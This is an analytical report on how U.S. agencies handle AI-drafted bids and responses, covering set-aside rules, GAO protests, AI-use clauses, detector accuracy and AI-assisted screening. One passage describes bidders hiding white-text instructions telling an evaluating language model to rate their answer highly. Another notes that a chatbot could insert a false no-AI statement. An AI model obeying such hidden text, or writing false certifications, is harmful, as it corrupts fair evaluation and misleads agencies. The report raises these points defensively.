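Suppose 40 small firms tell the highway office that they can supply crack-detection software. Seventeen of them don't name a project. Eleven give a contract number that doesn't exist, belongs to another company, or covers unrelated work. The office calls the customers of the remaining twelve. Nine customers say the firm only took photographs, two never call back, and one confirms that the software found cracks on its bridges.

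On this evidence, the office has one verified firm and no good reason to expect a second competitive offer, so the rule does not require a set-aside. The two unanswered calls matter more than the other 37 claims because confirming even one of those projects could oblige the office to reserve the contract. The rule requires only a reasonable expectation, not proof. The office should try both customers again and ask the two firms for another contact before it decides.

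Whether 40 unchecked claims are good evidence that at least two are true depends on how often such claims are true. If each has an independent 5% chance of being true, the chance that at least two are true is about 60%. At 1% each, it is about 6%. Before checking, the office doesn't know which figure is closer, and the FAR sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable expectation". Claims that chatbots drafted from the same notice are also unlikely to be independent of each other.

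If only one firm passes verification, the office can open the competition to companies of every size, and the verified firm can still bid. The office could also consider a partial set-aside if the work divides into distinct portions. Training bridge inspectors to use the software might be one portion, if the office expects competitive offers for it from two small firms.

The officer may also consider an award without competition, depending on who owns the verified firm and where it is. For firms certified under the HUBZone program, which supports businesses in designated areas, the limit is $5.5 million outside manufacturing. For firms owned by service-disabled veterans, it is $5 million. The highway office's $4 million is below both limits. The officer must first conclude that a second firm of the same kind is unlikely to bid, that the verified firm is responsible and that the price is fair.

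The 40 claims can still cause trouble after the office has checked them. A representative of the Small Business Administration (SBA) may look at the file and recommend a set-aside. A contracting officer who rejects the recommendation has five working days to tell the SBA in writing. The representative then has two working days to appeal to the head of the contracting office, and the purchase stops until that person decides. A 40-row table with one reason per firm would help a great deal then.

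### Getting the set-aside wrong in either direction

The dispute in GAO's *LJR Solutions, LLC* (2026) closely resembles the example. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) wanted scientific and technical support services and reviewed 22 capability statements that companies sent in response to a January 2024 notice. It judged two small firms capable and 12 more potentially capable. After individual meetings, it found one of the 12 capable, two still potentially capable and nine not capable. Nobody suggested that chatbots had written the statements, so written claims were already a poor guide to ability.

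NIH now had three capable small firms, but it still opened the competition to large companies because it believed the work needed at least eight contracts. In 2026 a different contracting officer reviewed the same 22 statements and concluded that no firm, large or small, could do all the work independently. LJR, a small business, protested.

GAO sustained the protest in August. The officer had not explained why the three firms were no longer capable, and had written only that "several" or "certain" unnamed firms fell short. The officer had also held small firms to an unfair standard, since large firms would need partners too and the RFP allowed subcontractors. NIH also could not avoid the rule just because it expected too few small firms to fill all eight contracts. GAO recommended that NIH decide again whether to set aside all or part of the work, with new market research if appropriate.

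The highway office therefore needs a more specific reason than "we couldn't verify the other 39." It should record what each firm failed to show before it issues the RFP. NIH's officer apparently didn't write down the reasoning until more than a month after the RFP came out. The office also shouldn't reject a small firm just because it would rely on a subcontractor for part of the work.

Agencies can also lose a protest by setting a contract aside too readily. In the 2024 case of Knudsen Systems, the Navy reserved a sonar equipment purchase for small businesses. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it then amended the solicitation to require bidders to make the items themselves or buy them from a small domestic manufacturer. GAO found the Navy's research insufficient to show that two small firms could probably meet those terms at a fair price. Crowell & Moring's *Et ‘two,’ GAO?* (2024) called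 it the first successful challenge of this kind in nearly a decade, so the risk is small. But an office that reserves a contract based on 40 unchecked claims would struggle to defend its decision. If it later tightens its crack width requirement, it should ask the verified firms again.

The rule of two may change. The June 2026 package of proposed rules left out FAR Part 19, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), and September's second round didn't include it either. The law firm Schwabe notes that no statute requires the rule above the simplified acquisition threshold. A separate proposal would end every non-statutory FAR section after four years unless the government renews it, and that could apply to the rule.

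Part 19 already says only that officers "may" use set-asides for orders under existing multiple-award contracts. PubKGroup, a procurement news service, published a law firm's view that withdrawing proposed SBA rules on such orders somewhat narrows the rule's reach.

In August 2026, the SBA proposed new size standards that would classify more than 110,000 additional companies as small businesses, according to Bennet (2026), *SBA to Simplify Small Business Size Standards*. Government contracts attorneys quoted in Law360's *Proposed Small-Biz Standards Could Hurt Smaller Cos* expect more set-asides but harder competition for the smallest firms. Agencies will probably also have more small-business claims to check.

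### Poor market research in court

An agency can win a bid protest despite poor market research, as the Army did in *Hydraulics International v. United States*. The Army planned to buy 202 ground power units for helicopters from Sun Test Systems without competition, according to PubKGroup's *Protester Moves for Preliminary Injunction, Fails to Demonstrate Likelihood of Success*. Hydraulics International, a rival manufacturer, argued that the Army had failed to do meaningful market research and wrongly excluded the company.

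The Court of Federal Claims also criticized the Army's market research, calling it "anemic", according to the law firm Pillsbury's *COFC Slams Army’s Market Research*. The Army's two main documents lacked detail and relied on outdated information, and the court suggested that the research may have been a pretext. Bloomberg Government's *Hydraulics’ Protest Tossed for Inability to Produce Power Unit* (2025) reports that Judge David Tapp called the Army's conduct "deeply troubling".

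Hydraulics lost anyway because it lacked standing, the right to bring the case. It had to show a substantial chance of winning the contract, or at least a real competitive injury. Its chief executive declared that the company could meet the requirements with time, but the declarations showed that it needed another five to six months of development. Hydraulics also questioned whether Sun Test's unit complied. The court replied that the Army had tested the unit and found it compliant, and that a rival's faults could not make up for Hydraulics' own, as Pillsbury explains. The court entered judgment in October 2025 and released its opinion on 20 November. In January 2025, GAO had denied an earlier protest against the same plan (*Hydraulics International, Inc*, 2025).

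The Army's fault was too little inquiry rather than too many answers, and the case did not involve AI. But an office that gives up on 500 responses and buys from a company it already knows could leave a very similar file. That office would be unwise to count on the same escape, because LJR could compete for the NIH work and GAO needed to find only that a set-aside would have put the company in a better position.

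The declarations also show why an agency should ask for a date in an RFI. Hydraulics could meet the requirement only if the Army was willing to wait about half a year. If the Army had asked when it could test a working unit, it would have learned this before the case went to court.

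## Rules on AI use in submissions, and whether they can be enforced

Better questions make a chatbot less useful to a company with nothing to report. Some agencies have gone further and made rules about chatbot use, which range from asking respondents to name the chatbot on the cover page to banning chatbots.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department's acquisition LAB, the source of the 40% figure discussed earlier, posted the *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR) Appendix*, which arranges sample clauses from permissive to strict. Some come from real solicitations and name the agency, and the rest appear to be the LAB's own drafts. FAIR itself ends with a disclaimer that it is "merely an idea or opinion of The LAB" and not legal or policy guidance, so a contracting officer who copies a sample clause can't defend it by citing the LAB.

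### No government-wide rule so far

The LAB found no government-wide prohibition or guidance on AI-written bids, either in the FAR overhaul or elsewhere, and that still seems to be the case. The Bid Lab, a bid consultancy, reached the same conclusion when it updated its guide *Using AI RFP Solutions* (2024) in late August 2026. In mid-October, Wilkinson reported that agencies were still considering what to do.

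A new federal clause that took effect on 19 October protects government data inside language models that agencies buy, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Bidders can easily mistake it for a rule on AI use in submissions. The clause does not apply when the contractor uses such models only in its own internal systems. Drafting a proposal with a chatbot therefore doesn't trigger it, but selling the agency a chatbot probably does. If the highway office's crack-detection software let inspectors question a language model about bridge records, the clause could apply even if an engineer had written the proposal without AI.

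For now, a bidder's duties depend on the individual solicitation. The agency's powers do too, because evaluators may judge a proposal only on the terms stated in the RFP.

### Four clauses in order of strictness

NASA required bidders only to disclose AI use in its RFP for SEWP VI, a government-wide contract for information technology. Each bidder had to identify any "consultants, generative artificial intelligence, and/or sub-contractors" used in writing the proposal. Bidders listed these on a cover page outside the page limit, and NASA wanted the list for information only.

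A bidder could satisfy this clause by writing only "ChatGPT". NASA would then know that the firm used AI, but not which pages the chatbot wrote or whether anybody checked them. NASA also couldn't distinguish a firm that used AI and left the line blank from one that used none. Since the answer didn't affect the rating, NASA had little reason to investigate. The clause does sensibly treat a chatbot like any other hired writer. Federal bidders have paid proposal consultants for decades, and few agencies thought this made a proposal dishonest.

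ROSES, the yearly call for research proposals from NASA's Science Mission Directorate, permits both generative AI and professional writers but holds proposers responsible for accuracy. Proposers must also cite any material that isn't the team's own product. For AI, the citation must give the program's name and version, the date and time, and a statement of how the team used it.

NASA can learn from a good citation which parts of a proposal to read with more suspicion. But the citation format suits a single question put to a chatbot on one day. A team that revises a proposal with a chatbot for three weeks may have 200 exchanges and no obvious date to cite. The team will probably write one vague sentence, and NASA will learn about as much as it did from SEWP VI.

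The Commerce Department set stricter rules in a quote request known as NETS, which called for 500-word narratives. The notice says that AI is "expressly discouraged" for these narratives. By submitting a response, a company also certifies that it wrote them without AI assistance. The contracting officer has sole discretion to disqualify a company that violates this rule.

"Discouraged" in the first sentence implies that the company has a choice, but the certification in the second removes it. A firm that read only the first sentence could use a chatbot and make a false certification just by submitting its quote. The agency learns almost nothing from the certification, because every quote carries it automatically. The ban also covers "AI-assisted writing tools", which seems to include many grammar checkers. The rule is at least easy to follow honestly, because an engineer can write 500 words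 in an hour or two.

In one solicitation, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, required firms to state clearly that they had not used AI to generate the contents or response. Firms that left out this statement were ineligible for evaluation and award.

NOAA's clause is the easiest of the four to apply, since a clerk can check for the required statement in a minute, but the clerk can't tell from this check whether the statement is true. An experienced company that wrote its submission without AI is disqualified if it overlooked the requirement. A reseller that pasted the whole solicitation into a chatbot may well remain eligible, because a chatbot that follows instructions carefully could include the statement that no AI was used.

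The four clauses also differ in which uses of AI they cover. The table compares them with the model clause in FAIR for three ways a firm might write the same page. Where the wording is unclear, the table gives the most likely reading.

| Clause | Engineer writes, chatbot fixes grammar | Chatbot drafts from the firm's records, engineer checks every claim | Chatbot drafts from the notice, nobody checks |
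|---|---|---|---|
| SEWP VI | Name the tool | Name the tool | Name the tool |
| ROSES | Probably nothing to cite | Cite | Cite |
| NETS | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| NOAA | Probably allowed | Barred | Barred |
| FAIR's model clause | Probably disclose | Disclose, and describe the check | Disclose, with no check to describe |

None of the four real clauses distinguishes proposals in the second column from those in the third, although an agency has good reason to want the former and avoid the latter. Only FAIR's model clause does, by requiring the firm to describe any human review. The agency has to rely on the firm to tell the truth, but human review is at least the right thing to ask about.

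The model clause requires a company that submits AI-assisted content to affirm that nothing restricts the government's "unlimited rights" to use, disclose or modify that content for any government purpose. But proposals often contain trade secrets, which agencies normally have to protect. A firm that used a chatbot to edit a confidential technical description could reasonably worry that it was giving up more rights than a rival that hadn't used one. An agency that borrows the clause should probably omit this affirmation or ask its lawyers to rewrite it.

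### Judging authorship by style

Several sample rules that go further than disclosure but stop short of prohibition depend on the evaluator's judgment of the text. Under one, evaluators may lower a rating for inconsistencies in tone, style or accuracy that might indicate unsupervised AI use. Under another, a proposal showing "excessive reliance" on AI may lose technical points.

Inaccuracy is a fair reason to mark down any proposal. Inconsistent tone is a poor sign of AI use and may even suggest that people wrote the proposal, because the tone usually varies when several engineers each write a chapter, and a chatbot would have made the tone consistent.

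A stricter sample lets the agency compare a proposal with a chatbot's output and remove the proposal if the two are "subjectively similar". But RFPs often dictate structure and vocabulary. If the highway office tells every bidder to describe image capture, crack measurement and engineer review in that order, honest answers will resemble one another and the chatbot's. The same sample mentions document metadata, which may record who created a file and when. A firm can remove that metadata by pasting the text into a new document, and many firms do so innocently when they assemble a proposal from several files.

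One prohibition is narrower and more promising. It requires staff with direct knowledge of the work to write the company's accounts of past experience without AI. The agency still can't verify who wrote an account, but it can call the person who supposedly did the work and ask about it, which is a better use of its time than analyzing prose.

### How well AI detectors work

An AI detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Its false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, and its miss rate is the share of AI-written texts that it fails to flag. Vendors can lower one rate by letting the other rise, so a single "accuracy" figure is of little use without both rates.

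The better commercial detectors have improved a great deal. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them, Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, and an older open-source detector based on the RoBERTa model. The test used nearly 2,000 human-written passages, including news articles, reviews and résumés, and AI counterparts produced by four language models. Pangram did best, with false-positive and miss rates close to zero on most material. It was the only detector that could meet a false-positive limit of 0.5% without missing much more AI text. It also performed well on text rewritten by a "humanizer", a tool that alters AI text to escape detection.

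The open-source detector flagged about 30% to 69% of human-written text as AI-generated, depending on the kind of passage, which makes it unusable for this purpose. In NETS, the Commerce Department reserved the right to use "open-source AI detection tools". An office that used one could disqualify a large share of its honest bidders.

People who often use language models for writing can detect AI-generated text as well as the best software. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer showed 300 English articles to five such people, whose majority vote was wrong on only one. People who rarely used the models did little better than chance, so an agency can't assume that experienced proposal evaluators have this skill.

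Text that AI has lightly edited is harder for detectors to classify than text it wrote entirely. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had language models polish human-written text to varying degrees, then ran more than 10,000 samples through about a dozen detectors. The detectors often flagged text that a model had barely changed, and they were poor at distinguishing slight polishing from heavy rewriting. A bidder whose engineer wrote the page and used a chatbot to correct the grammar could therefore get the same result as one whose chatbot wrote everything.

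Detectors may also be more likely to wrongly flag text by people writing in a second language. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, about 61% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. Detectors have changed a lot since, and the best current ones are probably much fairer. An agency should still check for this bias, because engineers who write English as a second language are among the people AI assistance helps most.

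None of these studies tested federal proposals, which are full of standard phrases and sentences copied from the RFP. The language models in the 2025 studies are also much less advanced than those bidders now use.

### Two hundred honest firms

Suppose the highway office bans AI and receives 500 proposals, 200 written by people without AI and 300 written by chatbots. The office uses a detector with a 2% false-positive rate and a 10% miss rate.

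The detector wrongly flags four of the 200 honest firms. It correctly flags 270 of the 300 firms that broke the rule, and the other 30 stay in the competition. Only four of the 274 flags are wrong, about 1.5%, but one of the four could be the company that has photographed bridges for a decade.

If just ten firms had used AI, the detector would flag nine of them and the same four honest firms, so almost a third of the flags would be wrong. The office can't tell from the flags alone which situation it is in.

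A better detector would reduce false accusations but not eliminate them. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, an office that screens submissions from 200 honest firms should expect to accuse one of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accuses at least one is about 63%. At a rate of 0.1%, that chance falls to about 18%.

An agency can measure a detector's false-positive rate on its own material before relying on it. Proposals received before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are almost all human-written. If the highway office ran 200 of them through a detector and got no flags, it could be fairly confident that the rate on such proposals was below about 1.5%. To estimate how often the detector misses AI-generated text, staff could have current chatbots answer the same old RFPs, then edit some of the drafts by hand. They should use only a system the agency has approved for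 confidential proposals. FAIR likewise prefers agency-approved detectors.

Even a perfect detector would show only that a chatbot had drafted a page, which is not what agencies need to know for most purposes. The highway office, for example, wants to know whether the software finds cracks. A flag is most useful as a reason to ask the firm more questions, perhaps in the short interview that FAIR suggests, and is a bad reason to exclude anyone without further inquiry.

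### What a weak ban costs

If an agency can't enforce a ban reliably, the firms that obey it bear most of the cost. In the earlier example, a ban would raise the careful team's cost from $5,600 to $8,000, enough to keep out the capable newcomer with a 3% chance of winning. A firm that lied about using AI would still pay $5,600, or $200 if it was also careless.

Some dishonest firms will hesitate to make a false certification, since it can carry serious legal penalties. An established contractor with many federal customers has a lot to lose. The deterrent is weaker for small resellers that doubt anyone will check, and these firms probably submit a large share of the AI-generated responses.

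Bans are also becoming harder to obey. Word processors, email programs and search engines now offer AI-written text by default. If an engineer accepts a suggested sentence while drafting an answer, the company may no longer be able to sign NOAA's statement honestly, and the manager who signs it may not know that AI was used. Unless the agency defines what counts as AI use, cautious firms will read the ban more broadly than others.

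### The case for and against disclosure

Disclosure avoids some of this trouble because an honest firm can use AI and say so. The LAB proposes disclosure in FAIR because it shows evaluators how the firm produced its content and helps them judge expertise and risk. An evaluator would want to read a safety plan closely, for example, if the company disclosed that a chatbot drafted it and nobody with safety training reviewed it.

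A disclosure question may also deter carelessness, because a proposal manager who must name the person who checked the chatbot's work has to find someone to check it. The answers would also give agencies data they now lack. The best evidence the highway office has at present is a survey that nobody can trace. If the office recorded AI use alongside compliance for a year, it could find out whether AI-assisted proposals broke the instructions more often than others.

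The full FAIR disclosure burdens honest firms more than the reseller, though. If it takes an honest firm two hours at $90 an hour, it costs $180, nearly as much as the reseller's entire $200 proposal. The reseller will have the chatbot fill in the disclosure as well. An agency would need 25 hours to read 500 disclosures at three minutes each.

In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm (2026), a lawyer who represents companies in bid protests, argues that agencies unfairly press contractors to disclose AI use while failing to disclose their own. The costly requirements Timm refers to apply to AI used to perform contracts rather than to write bids, but bidders may still resent having to disclose AI use when the agency won't.

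A more basic doubt is whether disclosures tell buyers anything useful. The closest evidence comes from forms on which vendors describe AI products they sell to governments. *New research*, published in techbetter, draws on completed forms and interviews with vendors and officials. It reports that vendors were not providing useful information for decisions, and that some treated the form as marketing. It recommends using such forms to start conversations, not to test compliance or quality. Vendors may give better answers about their use of AI in drafting, since such a statement is shorter and simpler than a product description, but they will have the same temptation to write something reassuring.

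Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. If half of the bidders use AI, a truthful yes distinguishes them from the other half. If 98% use it, an agency learns almost nothing from a yes, and a no mainly raises doubt about whether the firm understood what counts as AI use. Forbes and Barlow, writing for a defense acquisition symposium, describe a process in which AI increasingly helps to generate, evaluate and award proposals. In such a process, an agency would learn more by asking who checked a proposal's facts than by asking who wrote it.

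On balance a short disclosure is worth having and a long one isn't. The highway office might use something like this in its RFP:

> State whether generative AI drafted any part of this proposal and, if so, name the employee who checked the factual claims against your records. You need not mention spelling or grammar tools. We will not score this answer. You are responsible for every statement in the proposal, however you drafted it.

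A reseller could still name an employee who checked nothing. But the agency would have a person to call, and an honest firm could answer in five minutes. The contracting officer might withhold the answers from the evaluators until they finish their ratings. This would give up some of the benefit the LAB hopes for, but it would prevent a dislike of AI from influencing scores that the RFP ties to other factors.

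The office has less reason to ask the question in its RFI, because knowing whether a chatbot drafted an answer would do little to help it identify who can detect cracks.

### The NIH bar and the NIH cap

NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) set out two rules for grant applications, which took effect for the 25 September 2025 deadline. NIH will not consider an application if AI substantially developed it or any section of it, and it will accept no more than six applications a year from any one principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project.

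NIH acted because some investigators were submitting far more applications than usual. In its formal notice, NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round.

NIH's bar on AI-developed applications has the same weaknesses as the procurement bans. NIH allows AI for "limited aspects" of preparation, so somebody has to decide when limited help becomes substantial development. NIH says it uses the latest detection technology, but detectors are worst at making that distinction. The agency does have stronger sanctions than a contracting officer sorting bids. If it detects AI use after making an award, it may refer the case as possible research misconduct, disallow costs, or suspend or end the grant, according to *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (Norton, 2025).

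Universities also help enforce the rules. The University of California, San Francisco, will not route an application to NIH until investigators certify that AI did not substantially develop it, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. A two-person reseller has no such institution to check its proposal before it reaches the agency.

The cap is much easier to enforce, because NIH only has to count applications. The main complication is that the limit follows NIH's review rounds, so according to UCSF the 2027 count covers deadlines from 25 May 2026 to 7 May 2027. Investigators must track their own totals, and a few kinds of grant, such as some for training and conferences, are exempt.

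However, the cap can't do much to reduce total volume, because only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. If each of them had sent ten, the cap would have removed 52 applications per 1,000 applicants. It is better suited to stopping an extreme case, such as the investigator who submitted 40, before others copy the method. NIH (2026) repeated both rules in a reminder in May, so it evidently still considers them worthwhile.

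A similar cap would help federal buyers even less. The highway office's 500 responses could have come from as many as 500 firms, each sending only one. On the freelance site described earlier, most of the growth came from new applicants. An agency could stop duplicates by limiting each firm to one response per notice. A yearly cap across notices would be hard to reconcile with the legal requirement for full and open competition, and a reseller could get around it by registering a second company.

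Other research funders have split between these approaches. Smith (2026) reports in *Funding Forward* that China's science ministry has also barred applications substantially developed by AI, while European funders require applicants to disclose AI use.

### The British approach

The UK government chose disclosure for its own contracts. Its guidance, Procurement Policy Note 017, *Improving Transparency of AI Use in Procurement* (Cabinet Office, 2025), applies to central government departments and their agencies. It replaced a very similar 2024 note when a new procurement law took effect in February 2025.

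The note does not prohibit suppliers from using AI to write tenders. It acknowledges that AI may help them bid for more contracts and compares the risks to those of hiring a bid writer. Departments may ask suppliers whether they used AI, and the sample wording has suppliers confirm that they checked the results for accuracy. The answers are for information only, and evaluators don't score them.

The Cabinet Office also tells departments to plan for more tenders and clarification questions, and to consider extra checks on a supplier's capacity, such as site visits or presentations. This approach is more realistic than any of the four American clauses because it doesn't depend on detecting AI and puts most of the effort into checking whether the supplier can do the work. But site visits take time, and the note doesn't solve the workload problem for an office where three evaluators have 500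 tenders to review.

### What a bidder should check

A company should look for an AI clause before it starts drafting, because if it finds a ban after a chatbot has written half the proposal, it may have to start again or withdraw. The Bid Lab recommends reading the section on representations and certifications, where bidders formally vouch for facts about themselves, but reading that section alone isn't enough. NASA put its SEWP VI question in the instructions for a cover page, and Commerce put the NETS certification in the second paragraph of a clause that began by only discouraging AI.

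If the clause is unclear, the company should ask about it during the official question period, for example whether "AI-assisted writing tools" includes a grammar checker. A written answer to all bidders protects everyone, unlike an informal reply by telephone. If a required statement would be false, the company has to rewrite the affected parts by hand or not bid.

A company should also distinguish between using AI to write its bid and using AI to do the work. Timm describes a purchase in which NOAA accepted a 15% price premium partly because the winner proposed to use an AI tool to keep documents up to date. The evaluation criteria didn't mention AI, but GAO found that the tool was sufficiently connected to them. An agency may therefore welcome AI in the work while forbidding it in the bid, and a company that answers a question about one with a statement about the other could lose credit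 or break a rule.

Somebody then has to check every factual claim against the company's records, because the company vouches for what it submits, however it was drafted. Contract numbers, dates, customer names, staff qualifications and test results need the most care, because a chatbot can invent all of them convincingly. The Bid Lab advises naming one person to do the checking rather than leaving it to "the team". For a crack-detection proposal, that person should probably be the engineer who ran the tests, since a proposal manager may not notice that the chatbot has changed 0.3 millimeters to 0.03.

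Companies should keep restricted information out of public chatbots, along with their own prices, their customers' data and anything under a confidentiality agreement. An RFP for bridge software, for example, might include structural drawings that the agency doesn't want circulated, and a company may violate the handling rules just by uploading them to a consumer tool. Before using a tool, the company should find out whether the provider trains on what users enter, how long it keeps the material and whether its employees can read it.

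Finally, the company should record its AI use as it writes the proposal. ROSES calls for the version, date and time, which are hard to reconstruct a month later. A simple log would list the tool, the date, the section it was used for and the person who checked the result. For most proposals this takes a few minutes a day, and it lets the company answer truthfully if the agency later asks how a particular page was written.

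## Using AI to read and sort the responses

Agencies can use AI too, and an office with 500 responses to read has good reason to consider it. The risk depends mostly on the task and on how much work it takes a person to catch a mistake.

George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* distinguishes tools that apply fixed rules, such as page counters, from machine-learning tools that classify text and generative tools that draft findings. It argues that an agency needs more oversight and must explain more as a tool gets closer to subjective analysis. An office deciding what to automate will probably find it easier to start from the tasks than from the types of tool.

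| Job | How a person checks the result | Cost of checking | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Compare the two texts | Low | Discarding a real firm's answer because it resembles a reseller's |
| Checking compliance | Look for the item the tool reports missing | Low for attachments and page counts, higher for content | Rejecting a proposal that has the item in an unexpected place |
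| Extracting facts | Find the quoted passage in the response | Low | Taking a real figure out of context |
| Grouping similar responses | Read a few from each group | Moderate | Putting an unusual product in the wrong group |
| Summarizing | Read the whole response | High | Leaving out the detail that mattered |
| Proposing strengths and weaknesses | Read the whole response and judge it against the evaluation factors | High | Adopting a plausible finding that the proposal doesn't support |

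Even simple jobs such as counting pages and finding duplicates need some care. NASA's bidders disclosed AI use on a cover page that NASA excluded from the page limit, but a simple page counter might have included it. Two firms that gave the same notice to the same chatbot may send nearly identical text even if only one of them has photographed bridges before, so the office should put near-duplicates side by side rather than delete one.

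When the tool extracts a fact, the office should have it return the exact sentence and page number. Ordinary software can then search the response for that sentence, which catches invented quotations with almost no extra work. A person still has to check what the sentence refers to, because "0.3 millimeters" could be the narrowest crack the product has detected or the narrowest the firm hopes it will detect next year.

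Summaries are harder to check because the most likely fault is an omission, which a reader can only notice by going back to the original. George Mason's article describes a hypothetical agency that uses AI to summarize twenty proposals of several hundred pages each. A losing company then protests that the summary left out technical advantages described deep in its proposal. If the evaluators read only the summaries, they can't show that they considered those advantages.

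### Tools that agencies have described

GSA's Contract Acquisition Lifecycle Intelligence (CALI) comes closest to reading the proposals. GSA's *AI use case inventory* (2025) describes it as a machine-learning tool that compares vendors' proposals with the solicitation's requirements. After proposals arrive, the contracting officer sends them and the solicitation to a source selection module, which passes them to CALI. This description comes from an archived copy from January 2025, so the process may have changed. No known public test measures how often CALI agrees with human evaluators.

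Many of the procurement tools in GSA's 2025 inventory were still in development. One would copy contract data from documents, a task that takes 45 to 60 minutes per contract. GSA hopes to cut that time by 80%. Another would help agencies process public comments on proposed rules, a task similar to reading 500 answers to an RFI.

The Army's Determination of Responsibility Assistant (DORA) only gathers records for one part of the decision on whether a vendor should receive a contract. According to the Federal Acquisition Institute's *Determination of Responsibility Assistant (DORA) Bot*, it takes screenshots from two government websites, one of which holds information on contractors' performance and integrity, and copies the results into a standard memo. About 8,000 contracting staff used it. Route Fifty's *How the Army's DORA bot cuts manual work for contracting professionals* (2020) reported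 that DORA cut the time needed to determine whether a vendor should receive a contract from an hour to five minutes, which could be misread to mean that DORA makes the whole decision.

DORA follows a fixed series of steps and is not a language model, as an article on DVIDS, the military's media service, also notes. The U.S. Army's *5109.103 Policy* requires Army contracting officials to use it when they judge whether a company is fit to perform a contract. DORA would do little for an office with 500 proposals, because it doesn't read them and an officer needs the memo mainly for the company in line to win.

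General chat tools may matter more in practice. The U.S. Army's *Game On* describes a challenge that encouraged Army and Air Force contracting staff to use the military chatbot CamoGPT and other AI tools in their daily work. The first phase produced 85 use cases.

### A screen that is right 90% of the time

Suppose the highway office receives 500 answers to its RFI, and 25 of them are useful. A language model sorts the answers into those that staff should read and those they can set aside. It correctly sorts 90% of the useful answers and 90% of the useless ones.

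| | Useful | Useless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to staff | 22.5 | 47.5 | 70 |
| Set aside | 2.5 | 427.5 | 430 |
| Total | 25 | 475 | 500 |

Staff need about 53 hours to read the 70 answers at 45 minutes each, compared with 375 hours for all 500. About a third of the 70 are useful, compared with a twentieth of the full set. But the office misses two or three useful answers.

The 90% is an assumption, and a current model may do better on clear cases. But an office shouldn't choose a screen by overall accuracy, because 475 of the 500 answers are useless, and a screen that set aside every answer would be right 95% of the time.

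Losing two or three answers out of 25 is probably acceptable if the office only wants a rough idea of the market. It matters more if one of them came from the second capable small business, because that firm's answer could oblige the office to set the contract aside for small businesses. The losses are also unlikely to be random. A model that scores fluent, complete-sounding answers highly will tend to keep the resellers' answers and drop one from a start-up that wrote "none" under past projects and offered a test date.

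The office can look for useful answers it missed by reading a random sample of the 430 it set aside. If three of the 430 are useful, its chances are as follows.

| Answers sampled | Chance of finding at least one of the three | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31% | 38 hours |
| 100 | 55% | 75 hours |
| 200 | 85% | 150 hours |
| 271 | 95% | 203 hours |

A small sample is therefore a poor way to recover a few lost answers, and finding none in a sample of 50 is weak evidence that the screen lost none. It is better at detecting a screen that misses many. If the model had missed 12 of the 25 useful answers, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 77% of the time. The office can also use the sample to estimate the total loss. If a sample of 100 contains one useful answer, the estimate is about four among the 430, though the true number could be anywhere from one to about 20.

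The one-page form from the earlier section allows a quicker check. If staff spend three minutes on the project and test-date fields of each rejected answer, they can check all 430 in about 22 hours, and no one is rejected by software alone. Reading the other 70 in full brings the total to roughly 74 hours, a fifth of the original work.

The office could also test the screen beforehand by mixing in 20 old answers from companies that later proved capable. If the model sets aside two of them, it probably misses roughly a tenth of useful answers, although 20 is a small sample and answers written before chatbots may differ from current ones. Staff should also convert every response to plain text and check it for hidden instructions, since a company could use white type to hide a line telling a language model to rate its answer highly.

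This method suits an RFI. With an RFP, the office can't drop 430 proposals because a model predicted they were weak. The office can use the model to decide which proposals to read first, or to find those that appear to break a stated requirement. A person must confirm the fault before the office excludes the proposal.

### The Special Operations Command clause

A few defense solicitations now tell bidders that evaluators may use AI. The Department of Commerce's FAIR appendix reproduces one such clause, from US Special Operations Command's RFP H9240026RE001. The clause lets the government use AI to summarize proposals, check them against the solicitation and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses or risks. Only government personnel make the final evaluation judgments and choose the winner.

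SOCOM also promises to protect proprietary information. No proposal data may go to outside systems without suitable safeguards. The clause describes the AI tool as "output-only", explaining only that "any generated report data is not saved."

SOCOM helpfully told bidders in advance. But the clause treats a compliance check and a proposed weakness alike, although the compliance check takes a minute to verify and the weakness may take hours. Burr & Forman, a law firm that represents contractors, objects in *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* that strengths and weaknesses are essentially the entire basis for award when an agency weighs quality against price. If the tool highlights three weaknesses and misses a strength, an evaluator who starts from its list may make every final judgment personally and still get the proposal wrong.

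The firm also asks how a losing company could challenge the tool's output if nobody kept it. SOCOM could reply that the signed evaluation is the official record and that human evaluators discard rough notes too. The deletion probably protects trade secrets, but it also leaves the agency without evidence to show that an evaluator corrected the tool's mistake or that the tool never made one.

A better clause would keep the output in the contract file, with the same protection as the proposals. George Mason's article recommends recording how the agency used the tool, what it produced, what the evaluators accepted or rejected, and how they reached their conclusions. The highway office could do this in a spreadsheet with one row per proposed finding, listing the page it relies on and the initials of the evaluator who checked it.

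### TRAX and the White Sands contract

The best-known dispute over AI in bid evaluation concerns a roughly $450 million Army contract for support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. TRAX International lost the contract to Southwest Range Services, the incumbent. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) describes the evaluation in detail.

| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
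| Mission capability, overall | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Management and staffing | Outstanding; one significant strength, two strengths | Outstanding; two significant strengths, four strengths |
| Continuity of operations | Good; two strengths, one weakness | Outstanding; three significant strengths |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
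| Price | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

The Army official who chose the winner decided that Southwest Range's technical advantages were worth paying $29.4 million, or about 7%, more than TRAX's price. Under the RFP, the non-price factors combined were significantly more important than price.

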